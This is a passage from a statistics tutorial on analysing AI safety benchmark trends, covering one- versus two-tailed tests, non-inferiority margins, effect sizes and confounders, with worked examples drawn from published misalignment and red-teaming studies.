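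Even a real negative slope wouldn't show that the large Gemma 2 models are unusually robust. The smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, and this alone would tilt the line downwards.

### Families with only two models

Some studies test just two generations in each family. Two models are too few to test a family's trend, but the changes in several families can form a sample. Li and colleagues measured misalignment rates for nine older models and their successors. The rates changed as follows, with positive numbers meaning worse behaviour.

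| Family | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1 to 4.20) | +22.8 | 11.3 to 34.8 |
| GPT (5.1 to 5.5) | +14.9 | 4.9 to 26.2 |
| Qwen, small (3-30B to 3.6-27B) | +4.5 | −11.8 to 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 (0905 to 2.6) | +1.2 | −11.2 to 15.0 |
| Claude Opus (4.5 to 4.7) | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM (4.6 to 5.1) | −5.4 | −20.0 to 9.3 |
| MiniMax M (2 to 2.7) | −6.6 | −15.0 to 1.8 |
| Qwen, large (3-Max to 3.6-Max-Preview) | −6.7 | −22.3 to 9.6 |
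| Gemini Pro (3.0 to 3.1) | −11.8 | −26.0 to 2.3 |

To get these intervals, Li and colleagues drew 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculated the change for both models on the same draw, repeating this 10,000 times. The intervals therefore measure how much each result depends on the choice of scenarios, but not on the choice of families.

Treating the nine changes as a sample addresses that. The average change is an increase of 1.3 points, with a standard error of 3.7 and an interval from −7.3 to 9.9, so the results don't show whether new models are generally better or worse than their predecessors. The headline count of five improvements and four declines is no more informative, because several of the changes are too uncertain to classify as either.

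Although the average change is small, the families probably moved in different directions, because noise in the scenarios accounts for only about a third of the variance among the nine changes if the errors are independent. The secondary measure, average severity on a scale from 0 to 5, also showed improvements that the misalignment rate did not. It fell by 1.04 for GLM, 0.52 for Gemini Pro and 0.32 for MiniMax, and all three intervals exclude zero.

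*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) also found that families moved in different directions, but its evidence for change over time is weaker. The study tested an older and a newer model in each of four families that accept images as well as text, using 726 prompts by 26 red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful answers. Human raters scored every answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The paper reports that attacks became more successful against GPT and Claude and less successful against Pixtral and Qwen.

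| Family | Attack success rate | Ratings of 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o to 5) | 19% to 27% | 15.2% to 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 to 4.5) | 9% to 19% | 5.7% to 8.2% |
| Pixtral (12B to Large) | 62% to 55% | 53.4% to 43.4% |
| Qwen (VL Plus to Omni) | 39% to 34% | 30.9% to 26.9% |

The reported success rates nearly match the share of ratings at 2 or higher, so they include answers that raters found only mildly harmful. The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes only answers rated "moderately harmful" or worse. With that cut-off, Claude still gets worse but GPT improves. Ratings of "extremely harmful" fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5, while "mildly harmful" rose from 4.0% to 13.9%. The claim that GPT became less safe depends on giving mild harm the same weight as severe harm.

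The figures for the older models are also inconsistent. For prompts without images, the success rate against GPT-4o is 4.3% in the main text and 30% in the appendix. The rate against GPT-5 was 26%, so these attacks became either much more successful or slightly less successful, depending on which figure is right. Ford and colleagues describe a modest decrease, which matches the appendix.

The raters also changed between the two generations. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. The analysis includes 29 raters in total, so apparently nobody rated both. If the second group was more inclined to rate an answer as mildly harmful, every newer model would look worse than it was. Ford and colleagues used a mixed model with a random intercept for each rater, which partly allows for this. The standard error for comparing GPT-4o with a newer model is about 0.24, compared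 with 0.06 for comparing it with another older model that the same people rated. The increase for GPT on prompts with images is still significant, though Ford and colleagues caution that the fitting procedure did not fully converge.

Comparing changes between families is more reliable than interpreting each change alone. Within each generation, the same raters judged all four families, so a shift in strictness that affected every family equally would cancel out. GPT's change was 15 points less favourable than Pixtral's by the reported success rates, and 7 points less favourable with the stricter cut-off. This is stronger evidence that GPT lost ground relative to Pixtral on these prompts than that GPT itself became less safe. The comparison still cannot separate the effects of time and model size, because the newer Pixtral model is also the larger one.

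## Choosing a one-tailed or a two-tailed test

Family A's slope of 5 points per generation has a two-tailed p-value of 0.072. A one-tailed test for improvement, which counts only upward slopes as evidence against the null hypothesis, gives 0.036 on the same four scores. At the 0.05 level, the analyst can therefore report a significant improvement only with the one-tailed test.

The one-tailed p-value is half the two-tailed p-value because the t distribution is symmetrical. If there were no trend, a slope at least as steep as family A's would have a probability of 0.036 in each direction, and the two-tailed test adds the two probabilities. With four generations and family A's scatter, a slope has to reach 6.1 points per generation to be significant in a two-tailed test, but only 4.1 in a one-tailed test.

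### When halving the p-value is legitimate

The analyst has to choose the direction of a one-tailed test before seeing the scores. If there is no trend and the analyst picks the direction to match the observed slope, a test at the 5% level will find a significant rise 5% of the time and a significant fall another 5%. The false positive rate is then 10%, twice what the analyst claims.

The analyst must also be willing to treat a result in the unexpected direction as no result. Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, ask authors who use a one-tailed test to explain in print why they care more about one direction and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction no differently from a small, non-significant one in the expected direction.

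Without such an explanation, readers may suspect that the analyst chose the direction after seeing the data. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST* notes that this suspicion is likely to be greatest when the p-value is below 0.05 in a one-tailed test but above 0.05 in a two-tailed test. This is the case for Family A.

Some tests, such as the F-test, use only one end of a distribution but still count differences in every direction. For family A's slope, the F-statistic is the square of the t-statistic, so rises and falls both give large values and the p-value is again 0.072. Halving that p-value because "an F-test is one-tailed" would be a mistake. The F-test that compared all three families' slopes has no single direction, so a one-tailed version would make no sense.

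### The argument over one-tailed tests

Lakens (2016) argues that researchers with a directional prediction waste public money when they use two-tailed tests. One of his examples is a lecturer deciding whether to give students weekly quizzes. The lecturer won't use the quizzes if they have no effect on exam grades or make them worse, so a one-tailed test answers the lecturer's question with less data than a two-tailed test would need.

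To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a one-tailed test needs about 79% of the sample that a two-tailed test needs. The required sample is proportional to the square of the sum of two numbers from the normal distribution, one for the significance level and one for the power:

$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(1.960 + 0.842)^2} = 0.79$$

The gain in power from a one-tailed test is larger with very few models. If family A's true slope were 5 points per generation, a two-tailed test on four generations would have 48% power and a one-tailed test 73%.

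Part of that gain comes from a looser standard for claiming improvement. If a family has no trend, a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level reports a false improvement 2.5% of the time and a false decline 2.5% of the time. The one-tailed test reports a false improvement 5% of the time. The total is 5% in both cases, as Lakens says, but a reader pointed out below the post that the one-tailed test doubles the rate at which people adopt useless treatments. A developer that wants to announce progress has the same incentive to choose a one-tailed test as the seller of a treatment.

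*Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework* (Hurlbert and Lombardi, 2009) rejects one-tailed tests almost entirely. Hurlbert and Lombardi surveyed articles from 1989 and 2005 in *Animal Behaviour* and *Oecologia* and found one-tailed tests in more than 24% and 13% of them, respectively. They say that none of these hundreds of tests had a logical justification. They also describe how a researcher with a p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to quietly invent a prediction, rerun the test with one tail and get 0.04.

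Preregistration addresses the concern that researchers invent a directional prediction after seeing the data. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, defends one-tailed tests only when researchers have clearly preregistered them, since they then produce false positives at the same rate as two-tailed tests. Preregistration doesn't address the objection that a surprising result in the other direction may be important. Lakens replies that researchers can still describe such a result and test it on new data, because a p-value can't properly test a hypothesis that came from the same data.

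Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, argues that a two-sided p-value tests the hypothesis of no difference, so researchers who want to claim a difference in a particular direction should halve it. Rubin adds that researchers who test both directions this way needn't halve their significance level. Anyone who wrote "family A improved" could then use the halved p-value, 0.036. This keeps the error rate at 5% for each claim, but an analyst prepared to publish either an improvement or a decline would publish a false claim 10% of the time when there was no trend.

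The disagreement is partly about what a test is for. A one-tailed test suits the lecturer well, who has one decision to make and two possible actions. Hurlbert and Lombardi see a significance test as a way to summarise data for readers, and they would drop the fixed 0.05 threshold. Without the threshold, much of the dispute disappears, because a two-tailed p-value of 0.072 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.036 are the same modest evidence. Published safety trends have many readers with different decisions to make, so they favour the two-tailed test.

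### When a decline matters

The requirement to treat a decline like a null result is hard to meet for safety scores. A company deciding whether to release a model might accept a score that hasn't improved, but a decline would be a reason to delay the release and find the cause.

Suppose family A's slope were −5 instead of 5, with the same standard error. The one-tailed p-value for improvement would be 0.96. If the analyst reported only "no significant improvement", readers would probably assume that safety had stayed about the same. A slope of −20 would give a p-value of 0.998, and the analyst would report the same result. In a two-tailed test, the slope of −5 would still not be significant, but the slope of −20 would be (p = 0.005).

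One-tailed tests can still be reasonable for an optional safety measure. If a developer is considering a new safety instruction in the system prompt and will discard it unless it helps, a harmful instruction and a useless one lead to the same action, so the test doesn't need to distinguish them. This reasoning stops applying once the instruction is in use, because finding that it does harm would then be a reason to remove it.

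Sometimes there are good arguments for both directions. Jussim, a social psychologist, objected in a comment on Lakens's post that some of the best studies in the field compare theories with opposite predictions. Safety research has such theories too. A more capable model may be better at recognising a harmful request, or better at carrying it out.

In a follow-up post, Lakens (2016) suggests splitting the significance level unequally, for example 0.04 for the expected direction and 0.01 for the other. Family A's improvement would then be significant, since 0.036 is below 0.04, but a decline would have to reach almost 10 points per generation to be significant. Reversing the split may be better for a safety trend. With 0.04 for declines and 0.01 for improvements, a fall of 4.7 points per generation would be significant, and family A's rise no longer would be. The analyst has to choose the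 split in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the result they prefer.

### One-sided tests at 2.5%

Drug regulators deal with similar incentives, since companies run trials hoping to show that their products work. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics published in the United States by the FDA, calls the choice between one-sided and two-sided tests controversial. It prefers that one-sided tests use half the usual two-sided significance level, 2.5% instead of 5%, and requires companies to justify one-sided tests in advance.

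A one-tailed test at the 2.5% level has the same threshold for improvement as a two-tailed test at 5%. Family A's one-tailed p-value of 0.036 is above 0.025, so its improvement isn't significant on either test. This agrees with the ordinary 95% confidence interval, which includes zero. Using the 2.5% level gives up nearly all of the extra power that makes one-tailed tests attractive, but it removes the incentive to switch tests after seeing the data.

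In the twelve-model example, family A's result would not be significant even with a one-tailed test at the 5% level. The analysis plan applies Holm's correction to three families, so the smallest p-value has to be 0.0167 or less.

### Testing whether safety has worsened

*The Practical Alternative to the p Value* (Lakens, 2021) argues that statisticians should teach researchers which questions they can ask instead of telling researchers what they want to know. Before a release, a useful question is often whether safety has become unacceptably worse. This question is directional, so a one-tailed test is appropriate.

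The test needs a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening that the analyst will still treat as acceptable, fixed before seeing the data. With a margin of 2 points per generation, the null hypothesis is that the true slope is −2 or lower. For family B, whose slope is 1, the one-sided 95% lower bound is

$$1 - 2.92 \times 1.41 = -3.1$$

Here 2.92 is the one-sided multiplier from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The bound is below −2, so family B doesn't meet the margin. Equivalently, the slope is (1 + 2)/1.41 = 2.12 standard errors above the margin, which gives a p-value of 0.084. Family B shows no sign of a decline, but its four scores can't rule out a loss of 3 points per generation.

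| Family | Slope | One-tailed p-value for improvement | One-sided 95% lower bound | Meets a margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.036 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.28 | −3.1 | No |
| C | 3 | 0.084 | −1.1 | Yes |

Family C's improvement isn't significant, but its scores rule out a decline of 2 points per generation at the 5% level. At the regulators' 2.5% level, the lower bounds fall to −1.1, −5.1 and −3.1, and only family A meets the 2-point margin.

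A non-significant change is therefore poor evidence that safety hasn't worsened, and the FDA guideline calls it inappropriate to conclude non-inferiority from one. Seven of Li and colleagues' nine families had no significant rise in misalignment, but with a margin of 5 percentage points, only three of the seven (Claude Opus, MiniMax M and Gemini Pro) have intervals that exclude an unacceptable rise.

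Release decisions usually concern one new model, which an analyst can compare with its predecessor item by item. Family B's score falls from 84% to 81% between generations 2 and 3. Suppose the new model fails 30 requests that the old one handled safely, and safely handles 18 that the old one failed. The three-point fall has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it isn't significant (two-tailed p = 0.08). But the lower bound is −5.8 points, so the new model doesn't meet a 5-point margin. The developer could test more requests or hold the release, but couldn't claim to have shown that safety was preserved.

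### Choosing the margin

No formula can determine how much worsening is acceptable. A margin of 2 points per generation allows eight more unsafe responses out of 400 with each generation, or 24 more by generation 3. If a developer compares each new model only with its predecessor, losses within the margin can accumulate. Comparing each model with one fixed earlier model as well would prevent this.

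The FDA guideline says that the margin should be smaller than the older treatment's benefit in the trials that showed it works. Similarly, if safety training once raised a model's score by 7 points, a margin of 7 would allow the next model to lose the entire gain and still pass.

The guideline also warns that many flaws in a non-inferiority trial make it easier to pass. In an ordinary test for improvement, careless measurement usually hides the effect that the company wants to show. Here, it can hide the harm. Suppose a judge gives the wrong label to 20% of responses at random. A true safety rate *p* then produces an average score of

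$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

so every slope shrinks to 60% of its true value. A real decline of 3 points per generation would look like 1.8, which is within the margin of 2. An easy benchmark causes a similar problem, because models that pass every item will show no decline even if they have become worse at handling harder requests. Passing is good evidence only if the benchmark could have detected the decline in question.

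### Testing whether a score stayed the same

An equivalence test checks for changes in both directions. It is useful for showing that a new judge gives nearly the same average score as the old one, because a shift either way would distort a trend.

To test for equivalence, the analyst runs two one-sided tests, one against each margin, and both p-values must be 0.05 or less. For family B with margins of −2 and 2, the p-value is 0.084 against a slope of −2 or lower and 0.28 against a slope of 2 or higher, so the tests do not show equivalence. The 90% confidence interval leads to the same result because it runs from −3.1 to 5.1 and does not lie entirely between the margins.

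Although there are two tests, the analyst doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The true slope can't be both below −2 and above 2, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Equivalence is hard to show with few generations. With family B's scatter, the 90% interval for four generations extends 4.1 points on each side of the estimated slope, so it cannot fit between −2 and 2. Showing equivalence would require at least six generations and an estimated slope close to zero.

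### Two published examples

*AnesSuite* (2025) is a set of benchmarks and training data for anaesthesiology. It tests medical knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but its analysis compares slopes in the same way. *AnesSuite* claims in its main text that larger models gain significantly less on complex decisions than on questions that mix recall with simple reasoning. It tests this claim in an appendix with a one-sided bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to measure the uncertainty in the difference between the slopes, and reports a p-value of 0.0009. A similar comparison between complex decisions and factual recall gives 0.15. Doubling both p-values changes neither conclusion.

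The choice of tail matters more in another test from the same appendix. Extra training on anaesthesiology documents raised the best English accuracy from 49.7% to 51.2% and lowered the best Chinese accuracy from 65.9% to 60.0%. *AnesSuite* tests for a rise in English and a fall in Chinese, and each direction matches a result already described in the main text. The fall is significant with either kind of test. The rise has a 90% interval of 0.1 to 2.9 points, which implies a p-value of about 0.04 with one tail and 0.08 with two. Since the direction apparently came from the data, the two-tailed figure is the right one, and the English gain isn't significant at the 0.05 level.

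Nakao and Takemoto use a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of two groups, to test for a difference between proprietary and open-weight models. They call the test two-sided in their methods section but report a one-sided test in their results. The p-value is below 0.0001, so doubling it would not change the conclusion. If it had been 0.03, doubling it would have given 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and readers would have needed to know which test the pair had planned.

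A comparison of 14 fine-tuned medical models with their general-purpose originals used a two-sided test. This was sensible because earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training data are harmless. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates than their originals, and the overall difference wasn't significant (p = 0.45).

### Which test to use

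For most safety trends, the two-tailed test is the better default. The exceptions depend on what the analyst has to decide.

| Decision | Test |
|---|---|
| Did the score rise or fall? | Two-tailed test at 0.05 |
| Should a developer adopt an optional measure that it will discard unless it helps? | One-tailed test for improvement at 0.025, with the direction fixed beforehand |
| Can the developer rule out an unacceptable decline? | One-sided test against a non-inferiority margin, with the margin and significance level fixed beforehand |
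| Did the score stay about the same? | Two one-sided tests, one against each margin |

*One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research* notes that articles in education and psychology journals rarely report which type of test the researchers used. One sentence is enough to do so. For family A, it could read:

> The estimated slope was 5 points per generation (95% interval −1.1 to 11.1, p = 0.072). The two-tailed t-test and the 0.05 level were chosen before any model was scored.

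For a non-inferiority test, the sentence also has to give the margin:

A one-sided test, using a margin fixed before any model was scored, did not rule out a decline of 2 points or more per generation in family B's score (95% lower bound −3.1, p = 0.084).

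## Reporting how large the trend is

A p-value doesn't measure how large a trend is. Family A's slope of 5 points per generation has a two-tailed p-value of 0.072. A family with eight generations, the same scatter and a slope of only 1.3 points would have a p-value of 0.04, because the extra generations make the standard error much smaller.

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, warns that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes an experiment in which Facebook hid some positive posts from users' news feeds. The share of negative words in those users' own posts rose by 0.04 percentage points, or one word in 2,500. With about 310,000 people in the comparison, the p-value was 0.007.

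### Four measures of one change

Family A's score rose from 61% to 78% between generations 0 and 3. Analysts can express the size of that change in at least four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 78 − 61 | 17 points | 10.7 to 23.3 |
| Relative fall in unsafe responses | (39 − 22)/39 | 44% | 30% to 55% |
| Odds ratio | (78/22)/(61/39) | 2.3 | 1.7 to 3.1 |
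| Cohen's *h* | 2 arcsin √0.78 − 2 arcsin √0.61 | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.51 |

The intervals assume that the two models' results are independent, and they include only the noise from having 400 requests, not the scatter of models around the trend. The fitted line rises by 15 points over the same generations, so two of the 17 points are scatter.

The difference in points is the best measure for estimating how much harm a change prevents. A 17-point difference means the newer model gives 170 fewer unsafe responses per 1,000 harmful requests.

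The relative fall shows how much of an existing problem is left. If staff review every unsafe response, a 44% fall means 44% less work. But the figure depends on which outcome the analyst counts, since the same change is only a 28% rise in safe responses. Readers need both original percentages to interpret it.

Logistic regression gives an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. If an older model responds safely 61% of the time and a newer one 78% of the time, the odds ratio is 2.3, but the newer model is only 1.28 times as likely to respond safely.

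Cohen's *h* is mainly useful for planning. The arcsine formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that chance error is about the same size at every score. The number of requests per model that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with a two-tailed test at 0.05 and separate requests for each model, is then roughly

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{h^2}$$

For family A's change this is about 114 requests. Outside such calculations, *h* has no obvious meaning.

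The four measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger, especially near the ceiling:

| Change in score | Points | Relative fall in unsafe responses | Odds ratio | Cohen's *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% to 78% | 17 | 44% | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| 82% to 99% | 17 | 94% | 22 | 0.68 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.08 |

The first two changes prevent the same number of unsafe responses for a fixed number of harmful requests, but they differ greatly if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently at the model's unsafe rate, the first change raises the average number of attempts needed for one success from 2.6 to 4.5, and the second raises it from 5.6 to 100. Even the one-point change in the last row doubles this average, from 50 to 100.

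### The unit of a slope

A slope of 5 is hard to interpret without its unit, because the choice of unit can change which family appears to improve faster. Suppose family A's developer releases one generation a year and family C's developer releases one every six months. Family A gains 5 points per generation and family C gains only 3, but family C gains more per year, 6 points to family A's 5. Points per generation are more useful to a developer who wants to know what each round of training achieved, and points per year to someone who has to plan for the models of a particular date.

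Analysts usually report the trend with model size as the change in score per doubling of the number of parameters, which is the slope from fitting the score against the base-2 logarithm of that number. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is the change per tenfold increase, and multiplying it by 0.30 gives the change per doubling.

Martorell and Bianchi studied models' ratings of their own states and found that asking for a rating shifted the probes' readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. This shift shrank by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling of parameter count in the LLaMA family and by 0.11 in Gemma. LLaMA's slope is two and a half times as steep, but its models covered only three doublings, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while Gemma's covered almost five. Over the whole range, the shift shrank by about 0.84 in LLaMA and 0.52 in Gemma. Reporting the range along with the slope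 helps readers see that both totals are modest compared with 3.1.

Some analysts standardise the predictor, the score or both. Nakao and Takemoto standardised release date and log size, which makes the slopes for the two predictors easier to compare. However, a reader can't convert their 13.0 points per standard deviation of release date into points per year without knowing that standard deviation. Adding a few old models to the sample would increase it and change the standardised slope, even if the trend per year stayed the same.

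### Correlation measures fit

Standardising both variables turns the slope of a simple line into the correlation coefficient, *r*:

$$r = b \, \frac{s_x}{s_y}$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictor and the scores. For family A they are 1.29 generations and 6.95 points, so *r* is 5 × 1.29/6.95 = 0.93.

A correlation of 0.93 means that the scores lie close to a rising line, but it doesn't measure how steep the line is. A family that scores 70, 70.25, 70.5 and 70.75 has a correlation of 1, even though each generation handles only one more request out of 400 safely than the last. Similarly, Nakao and Takemoto's correlation between release date and violation rate shows that newer models tended to be safer, but not by how much.

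The correlation is also very uncertain with four models. The usual approximate interval starts by converting *r* to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 1.65$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 1 for four models. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.30 to above 0.99. Family A's scores are therefore compatible with anything from a weak decline to an almost perfect rise.

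Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) quote the statistician John Tukey, who wrote in 1969 that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for interpreting data with correlations instead of unstandardised slopes. Reporting both can also confuse readers. A study of how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability showed both in its method diagram, and a commenter on a forum post about the study complained that this was confusing. The commenter pointed out that the slope adds information only about the spreads of the two variables once readers know the correlation. Since the study had apparently scaled capability to a standard deviation of 1, the slope added only the spread of the benchmark scores. The commenter suggested reporting that spread directly or giving the slope alone.

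The algebra is right, and the slope alone is the better of the two options for reporting a trend. An analyst who also wants to describe the fit can give the models' typical distance from the line, which is 3.2 points for family A.

### Which spread goes into Cohen's *d*

Cohen's *d* is a difference divided by a standard deviation. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale gives a *d* of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 2 and 0.5 if it is 1, as *Effect Sizes* points out. In benchmark studies the bigger problem is that there are several standard deviations to choose from. Family A's 17-point change could have any of these values of *d*:

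| Standard deviation taken over | Size (points) | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Items, each scored 0 or 100 | 45 | 0.38 |
| Models, around the fitted line | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Repeated runs of the benchmark (supposed) | 2 | 8.5 |

The first value measures the change relative to differences between requests, the second relative to the ordinary variation among models, and the third relative to the noise in a single run. The third also depends on the benchmark's length. With four times as many items, the standard deviation between runs would halve and *d* would double to 17, though the models would be no safer.

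In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) calculated *d* over prompts. They tested whether models favour biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems, on the theory that models that value biology might be more inclined to preserve it. In each of 50 prompts, a model estimated the chance that each of three biological and three synthetic sources of ideas would lead to something better than the current best. The score is the average chance for biological sources minus the average for synthetic ones.

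They then trained two small models on papers about biological problem-solving. The score rose from −0.141 to −0.009 for Llama 3B and from −0.111 to −0.057 for Qwen 3B. They report a *d* of 0.87 for Llama, which they call large, and 0.58 for Qwen, which they call medium. Both use the spread across prompts, pooled over the original and trained versions of the model. Their other published figures give two alternatives:

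| Standard deviation taken over | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, original model only | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Prompts, both versions pooled (as reported) | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Changes on individual prompts | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The last row comes from dividing the reported *t*-statistics, 4.23 and 2.89, by the square root of 50. With that choice, Llama's effect would be medium and Qwen's small. A fourth choice, the spread of 0.036 across saved versions of Llama from later in its training, would make *d* about 3.7.

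None of these is the only correct *d*, so a paper that reports one has to say which standard deviation it used. The raw changes are clearer. Training narrowed Llama's preference for synthetic solutions by 13 percentage points and Qwen's by 5. Northen and Wang acknowledge that they don't know how such stated probabilities relate to a model's real decisions, a limitation that applies whichever standard deviation is used.

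### The smallest change that matters

The labels small, medium and large usually refer to values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed for both *d* and *h*. These labels don't reflect what is at stake. A rise from 98% to 99% in safe responses has an *h* of only 0.08, well below the value for small, but it halves the number of unsafe responses. That matters a great deal if the requests are for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, whereas for requests for rude jokes, even a 17-point rise might not justify more over-refusal. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, also advises against using Cohen's labels to decide which effects matter.

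A better method is to base the smallest change that matters on its consequences. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a month like those in the benchmark, so each point on the score corresponds to 1,000 unsafe responses a month. The developer estimates that a round of safety training justifies its expense and any extra over-refusal only if it prevents at least 2,000 unsafe responses a month. The smallest change that matters is then 2 points per generation. Like a non-inferiority margin, this threshold has to be set before anyone sees the scores.

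*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Effect Sizes*, describes two ways of basing the threshold on evidence. One is to derive it from a theory. Burriss and colleagues tested the theory that women's faces redden during the fertile phase to attract men, which can be true only if men can see the difference. Redness did increase, but too little for the naked eye to detect, so the result counted against the theory.

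The other method uses an anchor, a separate judgement of whether anything important has changed. Button and colleagues compared depression scores with patients' own reports of feeling better and found that the smallest meaningful improvement was a fall of about 17.5% from the starting score. A developer could similarly compare past changes in a benchmark score with changes in confirmed cases of misuse, though few developers will have enough releases to do this well.

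The threshold should be in points, not standard deviations. If the plan sets it at a *d* of 0.2, its size in points will depend on the spread in the data, which the analyst doesn't know in advance.

To show that a trend is large enough to matter, the analyst tests the slope against the threshold instead of zero. Family A's slope is (5 − 2)/1.41 = 2.12 standard errors above a threshold of 2, which gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.084. The estimate is more than twice the threshold, but with only four models the analyst can't rule out a true slope below it. The comparison between the first and last models is much more precise. At 2 points per generation, the threshold over three generations is 6 points, and the interval for the 17-point difference starts at 10.7. Generation 3 is therefore better than generation 0 on these requests by more than the required amount, even though the trend per generation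 remains uncertain.

### Why significant slopes tend to be too steep

When a study is small, only a large estimate can be significant. For family A, an estimate must exceed about 4.1 points per generation to be significant in a one-tailed test at the 5% level. If the true slope is 2, any significant estimate is at least double the true slope.

The standard error is also an estimate, so a series that happens to lie close to its fitted line can reach significance with a smaller slope. Allowing for this, about a quarter of four-generation families with a true slope of 2 and family A's scatter would show a significant improvement. The estimated slopes in those significant cases would average 3.2, or 1.6 times the true slope.

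In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. For large samples it is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. Their main example is a study of 2,972 people that reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

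The calculation needs a plausible true effect, which Gelman and Carlin say must come from outside the data. Using the study's own estimate would assume that the estimate isn't exaggerated. For family A, the other two families are a natural source. Their slopes average 2 points per generation, so a true slope of 2 for family A seems plausible, although two noisy slopes are weak evidence.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers would do better to report an estimate corrected for selection, or the critical effect size, than the exaggeration ratio. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines the critical effect size as the smallest effect that can reach significance with a given sample and test. For family A's one-tailed test, it is the threshold of 4.1 points. It is simpler than the exaggeration ratio because it doesn't require a guess about the true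 slope, but it doesn't estimate how exaggerated a significant result is likely to be.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, also argues that existing methods teach the same lesson more coherently. Gelman replies below the post that the calculation is meant for results selected for being significant. He rarely selects results that way, so he rarely needs the calculation in his own work, but he still recommends it to others.

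Selective reporting biases estimates of safety trends too. If a paper's abstract mentions only the families with significant improvements, the slopes it reports will be too steep on average. Reporting the slope of every family, significant or not, keeps the estimates right on average.

A very large effect can also be a sign of an error. *Effect Sizes* discusses a study in which judges granted parole in about 65% of cases after a break and almost none just before the next one. The drop had a *d* of about 2, far too large for hunger or tiredness to plausibly explain. The order of the cases wasn't random, and the stronger ones probably came first. A 20-point jump in a benchmark score after a minor model update is similarly suspect, and the first thing to check is whether the benchmark's judge or prompts changed.

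### Writing the result

The main result should give the slope with its unit and interval, along with the number of models and the number of families. Readers need both numbers because twelve models from one family support a different claim from twelve models in three. For the twelve-model example, the sentence could read:

> Across twelve models in three families, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely rose by 3.0 percentage points per generation (95% interval 0.9 to 5.1, with a separate intercept for each family). The slopes for the individual families were 5, 1 and 3 points per generation.

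## When a trend shows that an intervention works

Suppose family A's developer introduced a new safety training method with generation 2. The two earlier models averaged 65.5% on the 400 harmful requests, and the two later ones averaged 73.5%. This 8-point rise doesn't show that the method worked. Family A's fitted line rises by 5 points per generation, which predicts a 10-point rise between those two averages, so the models with the new method did no better than the family's overall trend.

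To attribute a rise in scores to an intervention, an analyst has to rule out confounders. A confounder affects both the score and the use of the intervention, so it can produce a rise that the intervention didn't cause.

### Rival explanations

General capability is the most common rival explanation. Newer models usually understand requests better, and a model that recognizes a disguised harmful request may refuse it without any new safety training. Developers also change many things at once. If generation 2 had new training data and a stricter refusal policy as well as the intervention, the scores can't show which change mattered, because no model had one without the others.

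Training on the benchmark can raise scores too. Copies of the test items may get into the training data, or the developer may keep adjusting the model until its score rises. Either way, the score can improve more than the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Selective release can raise scores without any change in the models. Suppose a developer trains five equally safe candidates and releases whichever scores highest. If each score has an independent chance error of 2.3 points, the released model's score will be about 2.7 points too high on average. A developer that tests more candidates with each generation could therefore get a rising trend even if safety never changed.

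### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. For each benchmark they subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, which puts all 12 on the same scale. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of the results:

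$$C_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

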